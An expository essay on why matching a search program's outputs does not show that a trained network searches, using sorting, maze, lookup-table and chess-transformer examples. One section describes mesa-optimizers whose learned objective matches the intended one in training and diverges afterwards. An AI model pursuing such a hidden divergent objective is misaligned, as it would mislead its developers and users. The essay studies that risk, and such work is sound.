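# Why matching a search algorithm's input-output behavior does not fix the algorithm a network implements

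## Functions, algorithms and search

Training adjusts a neural network's numerical weights until its outputs match a set of desired outputs, which often come from another program. For example, engineers can train a network to output the same moves that a chess program chose in many recorded positions. The chess program chooses by looking ahead. It tries a move, works through the replies, scores the resulting positions and compares them. The trained network gives its move almost instantly. It may use a compressed search, many rules of thumb about chess positions, remembered answers, or some mixture, and its agreement with the search program's moves is compatible with all of these.

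### One function, many algorithms

A mathematical function pairs each input with an output, and an algorithm is a step-by-step method for computing a function. Different algorithms can compute the same function. For example, insertion sort and bubble sort both put a list in order. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place among those already sorted. Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly, swapping neighbors that are out of order. Starting from 4, 3, 1, 2, insertion sort passes through 3, 4, 1, 2 and then 1, 3, 4, 2 before reaching 1, 2, 3, 4. Bubble sort produces 3, 1, 2, 4 after its first pass and the sorted list after its second.

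Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, use the same two algorithms to show that a tool that compares programs by their results cannot tell them apart. They scored pairs of programs on several similarity measures. The measure based on results gave a perfect 1.00 to pairs such as quicksort and bubble sort, which produce the same outputs but use different code and different steps. Zhang and Lu's own measure, which compares the intermediate solutions each program passes through, gave those pairs 0.46 on average. It gave 1.00 to pairs that go through the same steps in differently written code.

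That remedy needs access to the intermediate steps. LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts*, a textbook chapter by Michael Dawson, describes how to proceed without it. In principle, infinitely many algorithms can compute the same mapping, so people studying a device they can't open look for by-products of how it works: how long each problem takes, which intermediate results it reveals, and what mistakes it makes under heavy demands. If a calculator needs steadily more time for 9 × 1, 9 × 2 and 9 × 3, it may be multiplying by repeated addition. Timing is of little use with most neural networks, though, because a forward pass, one run of a network from input to output, goes through the same number of layers whatever the input. A hard chess position therefore takes no longer than an easy one.

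Marr, a vision scientist, built the distinction into a general scheme in his book *Vision* (1982), using a supermarket cash register as the example. The level of computational theory covers what the register computes (addition) and why addition suits the task. The level of representation and algorithm covers how the register writes numbers and the steps it uses to add them, for instance from right to left with carrying. The lowest level is the hardware. The levels constrain one another only loosely. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) had already illustrated this with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. Someone with a digital computer will use a fast serial algorithm, while someone with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical one.

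Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr's Three Levels of Analysis*, stress that Marr's top level covers why a system computes a function as well as what function it computes. Many readers of Marr leave out the "why". For a network that learns from another program's answers, the "why" is easy to explain because training favors agreement with those answers, and the "what" is at least partly known. The open question is which algorithm the network uses, which belongs to Marr's middle level.

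Marr's own work shows how little a theory of what the brain computes determines the algorithm it uses. He and Tomaso Poggio published one algorithm in 1976 for how the brain matches the images from the two eyes, and a different one in 1979, without changing their theory of what the brain computes. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the 1976 algorithm was wrong. Such experiments can distinguish between algorithms because, at the limits of their performance, different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways", as Marr put it.

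### Lookup tables, heuristics and search

Tic-tac-toe has few enough positions that a program could store the right move for each one. Such a program is a lookup table. It finds the input in a list and returns the entry beside it, and no entry affects the others.

Another program could follow rules such as "complete a line if you can, otherwise block the opponent's line, otherwise take the center". These rules are heuristics, which map features of the input to an answer without comparing the consequences of alternatives. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) point out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that simple rules are enough to play this game perfectly.

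A program could also try each empty square, play out every possible continuation to the end of the game, score the endings, and pick the square with the best guaranteed result. This is search, which generates candidate actions or states, evaluates them, and chooses by comparison, with later steps depending on what earlier ones found. If they break ties the same way, the table, the rules and the search return the same move in every position.

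Search programs share a basic structure. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, lists four parts: a representation of states, a model of which states each action leads to, a heuristic function that decides which states to explore next, and a value function that chooses between plans when the search ends. A heuristic in this sense guides the search, whereas a heuristic that replaces search produces the answer itself. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, has rules about which moves to try early and which to discard, but it still searches because those rules only direct where it looks.

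### Where search shades into heuristics

These definitions are clear for programs that people write but less clear for networks, mainly because of depth. Many search procedures run until they find a solution, while a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024), an essay on whether researchers should look for search inside networks, argues that a network must therefore approximate such a procedure with a series of heuristics. Search and rule-following would then both consist of heuristics and differ only in how the heuristics are arranged. The essay arrives at a definition broad enough to cover every reasonable kind of search, but calls it useless for finding search in a network. It suggests looking instead for component steps, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options.

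Others have had similar trouble. *Searching for Search* (2022) says that some things unambiguously qualify as search, but that no one has a good account of the general class. *The Heuristics Hypothesis* treats a network as a collection of small, simple functions learned from the training data, with several in each layer. On this view, the network implements any search or planning through these functions.

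Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* (2019) describes a different unclear boundary, between two kinds of process. A selection process tries out options and gets feedback on each before it settles on one. A control process, such as a thermostat or a heat-seeking missile, follows only one path and has to act well along the way. A chess program does both, since it compares many moves before making one, and every move it makes in the game counts. Selection can also change into control gradually. As options become harder to evaluate, a selection process can test fewer of them, and in the limit it must output a single untested option. Demski ended unsure whether the terms classify systems or only ways of analyzing them.

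*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) defines search differently, as a process in which both the next step and the stopping time depend on intermediate states. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, can apply a fixed sequence of operations in one forward pass, but it cannot continue for longer when a problem is hard. Under this definition, search in general requires the model to write out intermediate steps and read them back.

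The depth argument counts against unbounded search in a single pass, a limit that formal results make precise. But a search that weighs three candidate moves and follows each for two moves has a fixed number of steps, and the argument does not rule it out in a deep enough network. The distinction also remains meaningful even though a network's search would consist of heuristics. Bubble sort and insertion sort can both be written with comparisons and swaps, but they are different algorithms because they combine those steps differently.

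A usable criterion can therefore ignore what the algorithm is built from and when it stops. A network searches if it represents candidate actions or states, evaluates them and compares the evaluations, and if the comparison determines its output. A typical chess network scores every legal move in its last layer and picks the highest, which would trivially satisfy this wording. "Evaluates" therefore has to mean that the score depends on what the candidate leads to. A score computed directly from features of the current position is a heuristic.

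The criterion is also stricter than look-ahead, which means using information about later moves to choose the present one. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) reports look-ahead along a single line of play in Leela, a chess network, but does not test whether Leela compares several lines. A network might also compare two candidates in sharp positions and rely on rules of thumb in quiet ones, in which case whether it meets the criterion depends on the input.

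### Why the difference matters for safety

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer by this definition, because it runs no search, so behavior alone does not determine whether a system is an optimizer. A network that became an optimizer during training, which they call a mesa-optimizer, would have an objective that no programmer specified. That objective could match the intended one throughout training and differ from it afterwards. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red could learn to head for red objects instead. Whether a network searches internally also matters for proposals to build AI without goals by training a network to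 approximate Bayesian posteriors, the probabilities that hypotheses deserve given the evidence. A posterior has no goals, but a network might still compute its approximation through internal search or planning, so evaluating these proposals requires knowing whether the training produces such a network. However, Hubinger and colleagues concede that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective, and Demski objects in *Selection vs Control* that their definition leaves out powerful control processes, which could be severely misaligned without searching.

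### Training a network to imitate a search

In imitation training, a slow procedure labels a set of inputs and a fast network learns to reproduce the labels. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, did this for Hex, a board game where each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Their slow procedure was Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulated games from the current position, passes each result back up the tree of moves, and sends later simulations more often to moves that have done well. The number of visits to each move summarizes the results, and the search plays the most-visited move.

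Anthony and colleagues used the search, with 10,000 simulations per move, to label 100,000 positions. They trained one network on the chosen move alone and another on the share of visits each move received. Both networks predicted the search's first choice in only about half of the positions. The network trained on visit shares was stronger by about 50 Elo points, probably because its training penalized it less for confusing moves that the search had rated nearly equal. After training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, that network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, without building a search tree. This result shows similar playing strength, which is a weaker condition than agreement on outputs because a player can choose different moves and still win half the games.

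DeepMind's AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi and Go, uses visit shares as well, and closes the loop between the search and the network. As Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) describe it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the network takes a position $s$ and outputs a list of move probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ (the policy) and a number $v$ that estimates the result of the game. The tree search uses both, favoring moves with high probability, high value and few visits so far. Its visit counts become the target for the policy. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) gives the rule for the conversion. With $k$ possible moves, the target for move $i$ is

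$$\pi_i = \frac{n_i^{1/\tau}}{n_1^{1/\tau} + \dots + n_k^{1/\tau}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of visits to move $i$ and $\tau$, the temperature, controls how strongly the target favors the leading move. Suppose three moves receive 70, 20 and 10 visits. With $\tau = 1$ the target is 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10; with $\tau = 0.5$ it sharpens to about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

Training then lowers the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

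Here $z$ is the result of the game (−1, 0 or 1), so the squared term pulls the value estimate toward that result. The middle term is smallest when the network's probabilities $\mathbf{p}$ equal the visit shares $\boldsymbol{\pi}$. The last term penalizes large weights $\theta$. The updated network guides the next round of searches, whose visit counts supply new targets. Silver and colleagues ran 700,000 training steps of 4,096 positions each.

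AlphaZero as a whole searches, because its programmers wrote a tree search around the network. In match play, with a minute per move, it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, or nearly five million per move. The policy network on its own receives one position and makes one forward pass. Its training loss uses only the visit shares from the search and the result of the game, not the lines of play the search followed, the order in which it tried them or the values it found at their ends. The policy term is therefore the same for a set of heuristics that outputs 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 as for an internal tree search with the same output.

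## Why a loss on outputs cannot choose between programs

The policy term in AlphaZero's loss is one case of a general fact about training on outputs. Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on the input $x$, $s(x)$ for the search procedure's answer to the same input, and $\ell$ for a penalty on the difference between them. Training lowers the average penalty

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell(f_\theta(x),\, s(x))\big]$$

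where $D$ is the training distribution, the inputs that occur in training with their frequencies. The weights enter this expression only through the outputs. If two weight settings $\theta$ and $\theta'$ give the same output on every input that $D$ can produce, every term in the average is the same for both, so $L(\theta) = L(\theta')$. The loss would also be the same if the labels had come from a stored table with the same entries.

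The penalty on large weights in AlphaZero's full loss can break a tie, but it favors the network with smaller weights, which is not guaranteed to be the one that searches. The loss on outputs does not determine which of the tied solutions training tends to reach. That depends on training's inductive bias.

Ties between weight settings are easy to produce. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input by a matrix $W_1$ and the result by a matrix $W_2$. For any invertible matrix $G$,

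$$(W_2 G^{-1})(G W_1) = W_2 W_1,$$

so replacing $W_1$ with $GW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2G^{-1}$ changes what the middle layer contains and leaves the output alone. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) takes a random walk through equivalent settings of this kind, along which the weights and the middle layer change continuously while the output stays fixed. All of these networks still multiply by one matrix and then another, though, so I would not be safe in calling them different algorithms.

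 Ties between algorithms need examples of their own, and how many there are depends on how closely the outputs have to agree.

### Three strengths of agreement

A network that matches the search on every training example may still differ from it on other inputs. A lookup table of the training examples would match them equally well, whatever it returned elsewhere. Testing the network on fresh inputs from $D$ removes much of this doubt. If the network disagreed with the search on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the distribution, the chance of seeing no disagreement in $n$ independent tests would be $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $n = 3{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ that is about 5%, so 3,000 tests with no disagreement are good evidence that the two agree on at least 99.9% of the distribution.

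A network could match the search on every input with nonzero probability under the training distribution $D$, reach zero loss, and still answer differently on other inputs. Testing on more data from $D$ would not reveal this, because those inputs would not appear in it.

Even if a network matches the search on every possible input, it may use a different algorithm. The two then compute the same function, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, gives a small example, the mapping from 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 4, 6, 8 and 10. One algorithm doubles the input and adds two, $2x+2$. Another adds one and doubles the sum, $2(x+1)$. Given 3, the first computes 6 as an intermediate value and the second computes 4, and both return 8. Because the two algorithms agree on every number, Morrison turned to a different kind of evidence, how quickly trained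 networks learn altered mappings.

The same problem arises when outputs are noisy. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, compare a recurrent network of four noisy units, which feed back into one another, with a chain in which signals travel one way. For every input, the two have the same output probabilities at the delay when the experimenter reads the output. The average evidence that one trial gives for a network with output probabilities $P$ over a network with output probabilities $Q$ is

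$$\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

With $P = Q$ this is zero, even after a million trials. So a test that wrongly answers "recurrent" at most 5% of the time will also answer "recurrent" at most 5% of the time when the network is recurrent. By contrast, a recording from a single unit inside the network gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. He and colleagues also prove that every recurrent network has a one-way twin of this kind for any delay.

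In practice imitation is only approximate, as it was for the Hex networks. This looser standard admits every program that agrees perfectly and many others. If the loss counts disagreements and the tolerance is 1%, a program can be wrong on any set of inputs whose total weight is 1% or less. Two programs can also have the same loss but make their mistakes on entirely different inputs. A list of the mistakes is more informative than the loss, but a different program could still produce the same outputs.

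### A rule that matches a search

One example is a maze on a grid of five rows and five columns, with the start in the top left cell and the goal in the bottom right. Each of the other 23 cells is open or blocked, which gives $2^{23} = 8{,}388{,}608$ layouts. A move goes up, down, left or right to an open cell. The imitation target is the first move of a shortest route. A program finds this move by breadth-first search, visiting every cell one move from the start, then every cell two moves away, and so on until it reaches the goal. If some shortest routes begin by going right and others by going down, the program answers "right". If there is no route, it answers "none".

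Now suppose the training layouts are all ones where a simple rule happens to work. From each cell, the rule moves right if the cell there is open and otherwise moves down, treating the edge of the grid as blocked. Training includes only the layouts where repeating this rule leads all the way to the goal. There are

$$\sum_{d=0}^{4} \binom{d+3}{3}\, 2^{16-d} = 667{,}648$$

of them, about 8% of the total. Here $d$ is the number of downward moves the route makes before it reaches the last column. The binomial coefficient counts the routes with that value of $d$. Each route requires its seven intermediate cells to be open and the cell on the right to be blocked at each of those $d$ moves, which leaves $16-d$ cells free.

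On all these layouts, a program can get the search's answer by checking one cell. It answers "right" if the cell to the right of the start is open and "down" if it is blocked. This works because the goal is four columns across and four rows down, so every route takes at least eight moves. The rule moves only right and down, so its route takes exactly eight and is a shortest route. If the cell to the right of the start is open, the rule's route begins with "right", and the search also answers "right" because it prefers right on ties. If that cell is blocked, every route must begin with "down", and the rule's route shows that at least one exists, so the search answers "down".

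The one-cell rule therefore has zero loss on the whole training distribution, as do breadth-first search and a table of the 667,648 layouts with their answers. Testing on fresh layouts from the same distribution would reveal errors in a table that stored only 10,000 layouts and answered "right" to everything else, because "right" is correct for only 61% of the training layouts. The one-cell rule would make no errors on this test.

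The rule and the search give different outputs on a layout with a dead end. Below, S is the start, G the goal and # a blocked cell.

```
S . # . .
. # . . .
. . . . .
. . . . .
. . . . G
```

The cell to the right of the start is open but is a dead end. The one-cell rule outputs "right", while the search outputs "down" because every route begins that way. This layout is absent from training because the repeated rule gets stuck on it. Many other layouts are absent for the same reason but do not distinguish the one-cell rule from the search, because the repeated rule gets stuck only after a correct first move, on which the two agree.

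Passing the dead-end test does not establish that the network searches, either. A rule could answer "right" when the cell to the right is open, unless both cells onward from that cell are blocked. This exception never applies in training, so the loss stays at zero, and the rule answers "down" on the layout above. It fails if the dead end is one cell longer, with the second and third cells of the top row open and everything around them blocked. Another exception would fix that case too.

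Programs can also combine a rule with a search. One could run a full breadth-first search, discard the result and answer with the one-cell rule. This program contains a working search, but changing the search's result would not change the answer, so it fails the criterion that a comparison of alternatives must determine the output. Another program could apply the rule repeatedly to see whether it reaches the goal, return the rule's first move if it does, and run breadth-first search only if the rule gets stuck. This program agrees with the search on every layout, but it never compares alternatives on a training layout.

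| Program | Training layouts | Dead end above | Longer dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | all correct | down | down |
| One-cell rule | all correct | right | right |
| One-cell rule with exception | all correct | down | right |
| Table of training layouts | all correct | no entry | no entry |
| Table of all layouts | all correct | down | down |
| Search, discard, apply rule | all correct | right | right |
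| Rule first, search if stuck | all correct | down | down |

Breadth-first search, the table of all layouts and the program that searches only when stuck give the same answer on all 8,388,608 inputs. At two bits per answer, the table takes up about two megabytes, so it is a realistic alternative here, although a ten-by-ten grid has far too many layouts to store in a table.

### Block's lookup-table machine

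Philosophers have argued over the same gap between behavior and mechanism in debates about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would pass without thinking. The machine stores every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour and that reads as a conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. There are finitely many such strings, so a large team could in principle list them. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a string that begins with it and types the next sentence in that string. After the judge replies, it looks for strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

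This machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge might type, but Block judged it to have "the intelligence of a toaster", because people thought of every reply in advance. Block concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Block also tells of Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant, but they are not evidence of Jones's ability at chess. Unlike Jones, a network that imitates a chess program has to answer positions for which it has no move to copy.

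Block considers the objection that such a machine would be impossibly large. An hour's conversation allows roughly $10^{1500}$ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is arguing against a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies, and a counterexample only has to be logically possible to refute a definition.

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, works out how long a test a memorizing machine could physically pass. If a store of radius $r$ holds $\alpha r^3$ bits and conversation carries $\beta$ bits per second, the longest test is about

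$$t = \frac{\log_2(\alpha r^3)}{\beta}$$

seconds. With about 17 bits per second and one bit in every Planck volume, a physical unit vastly smaller than an atom, a store the size of the universe lasts 37 seconds. Making its radius ten times larger adds only 0.6 seconds, because each extra bit of conversation doubles the table. Allowing for the time that signals take to cross the store cuts the limit to about 27 seconds. A store one mile in radius with a more realistic density, a terabit per cubic centimeter, lasts less than six.

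Shieber's calculation is a strong reason to think that anything that passes an hour-long test is not a pure lookup table. The calculation relies on the machine's limited size as well as its outputs, so it is compatible with the argument that outputs alone leave the algorithm open. It also rules out only pure lookup tables, not compact sets of rules.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects to the toaster verdict itself. Suppose an intelligent program runs in a loop, reading each message, updating its store of knowledge and replying. Programmers often speed up a loop by "unrolling" it, or writing out its repetitions one after another. Because the test lasts an hour and the number of possible messages is finite, a compiler could in principle unroll this loop completely and work out every reply in advance. The result would be a giant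 set of if-statements equivalent to Block's table. Each step preserves the program's behavior, and McDermott sees no plausible step at which its intelligence would disappear.

It is harder to tell whether the final table is intelligent than whether it searches. Running breadth-first search once on each grid layout and storing the answers would likewise produce the two-megabyte table, which would then generate and compare nothing when it received an input. McDermott's gradual sequence shows that many programs lie in between, doing part of the work in advance and part on demand. All of them give the same outputs, so the outputs do not reveal how much searching happens when a program answers. This matters for imitation because the search procedure has already run on the training inputs before the network sees the labels.

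### How common the alternatives are

*A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions* (Ma and Hermundstad, 2024) gives an example that may seem less contrived than a table larger than the universe or a maze with hand-picked layouts. It lists every small program for a task that researchers have given to people, monkeys, rodents and flies. An animal repeatedly chooses between two ports. In the paper's version, one port gives a reward 55% of the time and the other 5%, and at each step there is a 5% chance that the two swap. The animal does not see the swaps and has to infer them from its rewards.

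The best strategy uses Bayesian inference. It estimates the probability that each port is currently the better one, updates the estimate after every reward or failure, and picks the port that looks better. The estimate requires arbitrarily fine precision. Ma and Hermundstad instead considered programs with at most five internal states. Each state specifies which port to choose and which state to enter next after a reward or a failure. The simplest sensible program, "win-stay, lose-go", has two states. It stays at a port after a reward and switches after a failure.

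Removing duplicates left 268,536 programs. Of these, 4,230 (1.6%) earned more than win-stay, lose-go, and only 58 of the 4,230 (1.4%) had a structure obtainable by dividing the Bayesian estimate into a few levels. The share of such programs among the good ones shrank exponentially as the permitted program size grew. Someone who concluded from an animal's success on this task that it was approximating Bayesian inference would be singling out a small minority of the programs that do well.

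Earning more than a simple baseline is a much weaker condition than giving the same outputs, and the good programs do not all behave alike. Ma and Hermundstad compared the sequences of rewards and choices that each one produces, up to ten steps long. Most were hard to distinguish from the other good programs, but 12.5% behaved distinctively and were also unlike the Bayesian ones. Detailed behavior therefore rules out more programs than a score does. However, Ma and Hermundstad had already removed programs that always behave identically to a simpler one, so the list omits many exact ties. The count also gives every program equal weight, whereas a learning process may strongly favor some of them.

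Trained networks differ internally as well. He et al. examined ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. For the same task, the smallest set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that could carry the answer had one head in one run and five in another, with accuracies of 99% and 97%. A different number of heads need not mean a different algorithm, and the two runs' outputs do not match exactly. But the result weakens the assumption that networks with similar training and similar scores use the same mechanism.

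### When the difference matters

If a fixed program agrees with the search on every possible input, a user who needs only its answers can treat the two as interchangeable. Calling the program a search adds nothing to that user's predictions. Someone using a calculator, for example, doesn't need to know whether it computes $2x+2$ or $2(x+1)$.

However, tests rarely establish agreement on every possible input. They usually support agreement only on inputs like those in training, and different algorithms can behave differently on other inputs. The one-cell rule and breadth-first search give the same answers on 667,648 layouts but opposite answers at the first dead end. Someone who knew which of them a network uses could predict the failure before encountering it.

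Identical further training can make two programs compute different functions, even if they agreed on every input beforehand. For example, let $r(x)$ equal $x$ when $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. One network computes $k\,(r(x) + r(-x))$ and another computes $a\,r(x) + b\,r(-x)$, with $k = a = b = 1$, so both return $|x|$ for every number. Suppose we train only these multipliers, using only positive inputs, until the slope there is 1.2. In the first network, $k$ becomes 1.2, so the network returns $1.2|x|$ for all inputs. In the second, $a$ becomes 1.2 but $b$ stays at 1, because $r(-x)$ is 0 for every training input. The second network therefore still returns $|x|$ for negative inputs.

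In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) used this function to compare networks built by hand to treat its two sides as one pattern with networks trained from scratch to fit the same curve. They repeatedly trained each network toward a new slope and back, using only the positive side, and measured how far the negative side drifted. The hand-built networks forgot substantially less. The advantage depended on keeping the slope changes small, because large ones could break the shared structure. The result shows that internal organization can affect later learning even when networks start with equal performance, but the experiments did not compare networks that search with networks that use heuristics.

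How easily a program can be modified directly also depends on its algorithm. If someone moves the goal in the grid to the bottom left corner, a breadth-first search program needs only one new pair of coordinates to be correct on every layout. The one-cell rule still outputs "right" on an empty grid, where the shortest route now goes straight down, and every entry in the table is still for the old goal. Lehman and Stanley describe a similar contrast between two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from a website where people bred images by selecting the ones they liked, and changing a single weight in it smoothly opens the mouth. The other was trained by gradient descent to reproduce the finished picture, and changes to its single weights tend to distort the image incoherently.

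## Tests on unfamiliar inputs and new tasks

The dead end in the grid example separated the one-cell rule from breadth-first search. The same approach works on a trained network whenever two candidate algorithms disagree on some input. A tester finds such an input, runs the network on it and checks which algorithm's answer the output matches. The useful inputs mostly lie outside the training distribution, because the candidates worth considering already agree inside it.

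With two fully written programs, one input can be decisive. But "search" and "heuristics" are names for large families of programs, and a family predicts an answer only with further assumptions about how well its members would cope with a strange input. The weight of a result depends on the ratio

$$\frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{search})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{heuristics})}$$

If a network that searches would solve a given puzzle 90% of the time and a network that relies on heuristics would solve it 30% of the time, a correct solution favors search by 3 to 1. If the heuristic network would solve it 85% of the time, a correct solution barely favors search. Chess researchers have measured the results well, but they mostly guess at these two probabilities.

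### Imitating Stockfish on new boards

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) reported the largest imitation experiment of this kind in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took 10 million games from Lichess, an online chess site, and had Stockfish 16 score each legal move in every position, taking 50 milliseconds per move. The scoring would have taken about 24 years on a single processor. Their dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion action-values, which are Stockfish's estimates of the chance of winning after a given move.

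Their largest network is a transformer with 270 million parameters. It receives a position and one move, and outputs a probability for each of 128 ranges of winning chances. A short program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest expected value. The program does not examine what each move leads to, so any lookahead would have to happen inside the network, during the single forward pass that produces each score. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to score positions instead of moves. For these, the program tries each legal move, runs the network on the resulting position, and plays the move that leaves the opponent worst off. This program is a hand-written search one move deep, although the literature calls all of these players "searchless".

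In a tournament between programs, the 270-million-parameter network reached an Elo rating of 2299, against 2711 for the version of Stockfish that had labeled its training data. A player rated $\Delta$ points below an opponent has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{\Delta/400}}$$

per game, so a gap of 412 points means about 8.5 points from 100 games. On 10,000 chess puzzles, where the player must find every move of the solution, the network solved 95.4% and Stockfish 99.8%. The network therefore failed about 23 times as often. Against human players in fast games on Lichess it was rated 2895, a grandmaster's level, but against other programs there it was rated only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that humans resign lost games that programs play on, that the two pools of ratings don't line up, and that programs punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

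They also note that almost every new game soon reaches positions no one has played before, and infer that the network cannot be relying on memorization and that a large transformer can learn an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based evaluation. The first inference is sound if memorization means storing positions with their answers, since only 1.33% of the puzzles began from a position in the training set. The overlap was 14.7% for ordinary test positions, but the shared positions were mostly from the first few moves of the game.

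The second half doesn't follow from the first, because heuristics also work on new boards. A rule such as "a knight that attacks the king and queen at once usually wins the queen" applies to a huge number of positions, nearly all of them absent from any dataset. A network with many thousands of such rules, and rules for weighing them, could score unfamiliar positions well without following any line of play. "An approximate version of Stockfish's evaluation" could mean that the network produces approximately the same numbers or that it computes them by approximately the same steps, and the experiment measured only the numbers.

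Some of the network's mistakes look like a lack of planning and have another cause. In overwhelmingly won positions, it sometimes drifted from one winning plan to another without finishing the game. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took, so mate in three and mate in five had the same label. A network that reproduced those labels perfectly, by whatever method, would drift in the same way. (In games against humans and other programs, they handed such positions to Stockfish.)

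Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers in a smaller network while holding the number of parameters fixed. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight, 81.3% with sixteen and 79.5% with thirty-two. They had reasoned that successive layers might carry out successive steps of a search, in which case depth should help. Depth did help up to a point, but rules that build on the results of other rules also need layers, so the gain is about as likely whether the network searches or applies such rules.

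### Stronger networks since

Other networks have since outperformed this one. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a 191-million-parameter transformer on games played by Leela to predict the move distributions produced by a tree search of 600 positions per move. They tested it in a setup modeled on that of Ruoss and colleagues, with the older network's rating fixed at 2299. When an outer program scored the position after each legal move, the new network reached a rating of 2466 and solved 97.2% of the puzzles, compared with 94.2% for the older network. When it chose its move in a single forward pass, it still reached 2374, with less than a fiftieth of the older network's computation per move.

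Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, trained this Leela network further by self-play without tree search, arguing that a move distribution from a search is a poor guide for a player that won't be searching. The gains were modest, with accuracy on 100,000 puzzles rising from 93.9% to 94.9% and the best version gaining about 17 Elo points.

Their measurements of the original network are more useful here. It solved 99.9% of puzzles with a forced mate in one move, 98.8% in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. The rate falls partly because longer puzzles need more correct moves. If the position after the first move of a mate in five is as hard as an average mate in four, the network finds that first move about 75% of the time (58.0 divided by 77.2). The same calculation gives 83% for mates in four, 94% for mates in three and 99% for mates in two. So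 the first move is also harder to find when the mate is further away. An internal search with limited depth would produce a decline like this, but so would heuristics, because the visible signs of a mate are fainter when it is further away.

When the network failed a puzzle, the right move was its second choice 71% of the time. An ordinary chess engine that has found a forced mate ranks it first, so these near misses look more like the result of rough estimates of each move's quality than of verified lines of play. But a noisy internal search would also produce near misses, as would a search whose result can be outweighed by other factors before the output.

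Puzzle scores are a doubtful measure of planning ability. Miłosz and colleagues trained another copy of the network on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose to 96.8%, the highest in the study, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points, so it hadn't learned a generally better way of looking ahead.

Miłosz and colleagues also avoid the word "grandmaster" for these networks, because the ratings behind it come from fast online games or from tournaments between programs. They know of only one match against a human outside Lichess, the same Leela network's 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). Badanin (2026) notes in *CHSM8* that engines that search are still far stronger than any network playing without search. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives ratings of 3652 for Stockfish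 and 3444 for Leela with its tree search, on a scale for computer engines that isn't comparable with the tournament figures above. This gap in strength limits how good any search inside the networks can be, but it doesn't show whether they search at all.

### Boards that training left out

A new position from an ordinary game still resembles the training data in most respects. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) looked for less similar positions. They trained their own 270-million-parameter transformer on ChessBench to output Stockfish's best move directly. Before training, they removed every board where a player has more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, and every board where a player has two bishops on squares of the same color. These positions are legal but rare because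 they require a pawn to reach the far side and become another piece. The removed boards made up 0.43% of about 528 million.

Mészáros and colleagues then tested the network on the removed types of position and on some stranger ones. In Chess960, a chess variant, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, subject to rules about the king, rooks and bishops. Another set of positions shuffled the pieces without those rules. The most extreme boards held the two kings, two to four white rooks and three to fifteen white knights. The network could choose illegal moves, so the researchers could measure legality as well as agreement with Stockfish 17.

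| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Two bishops on one color | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
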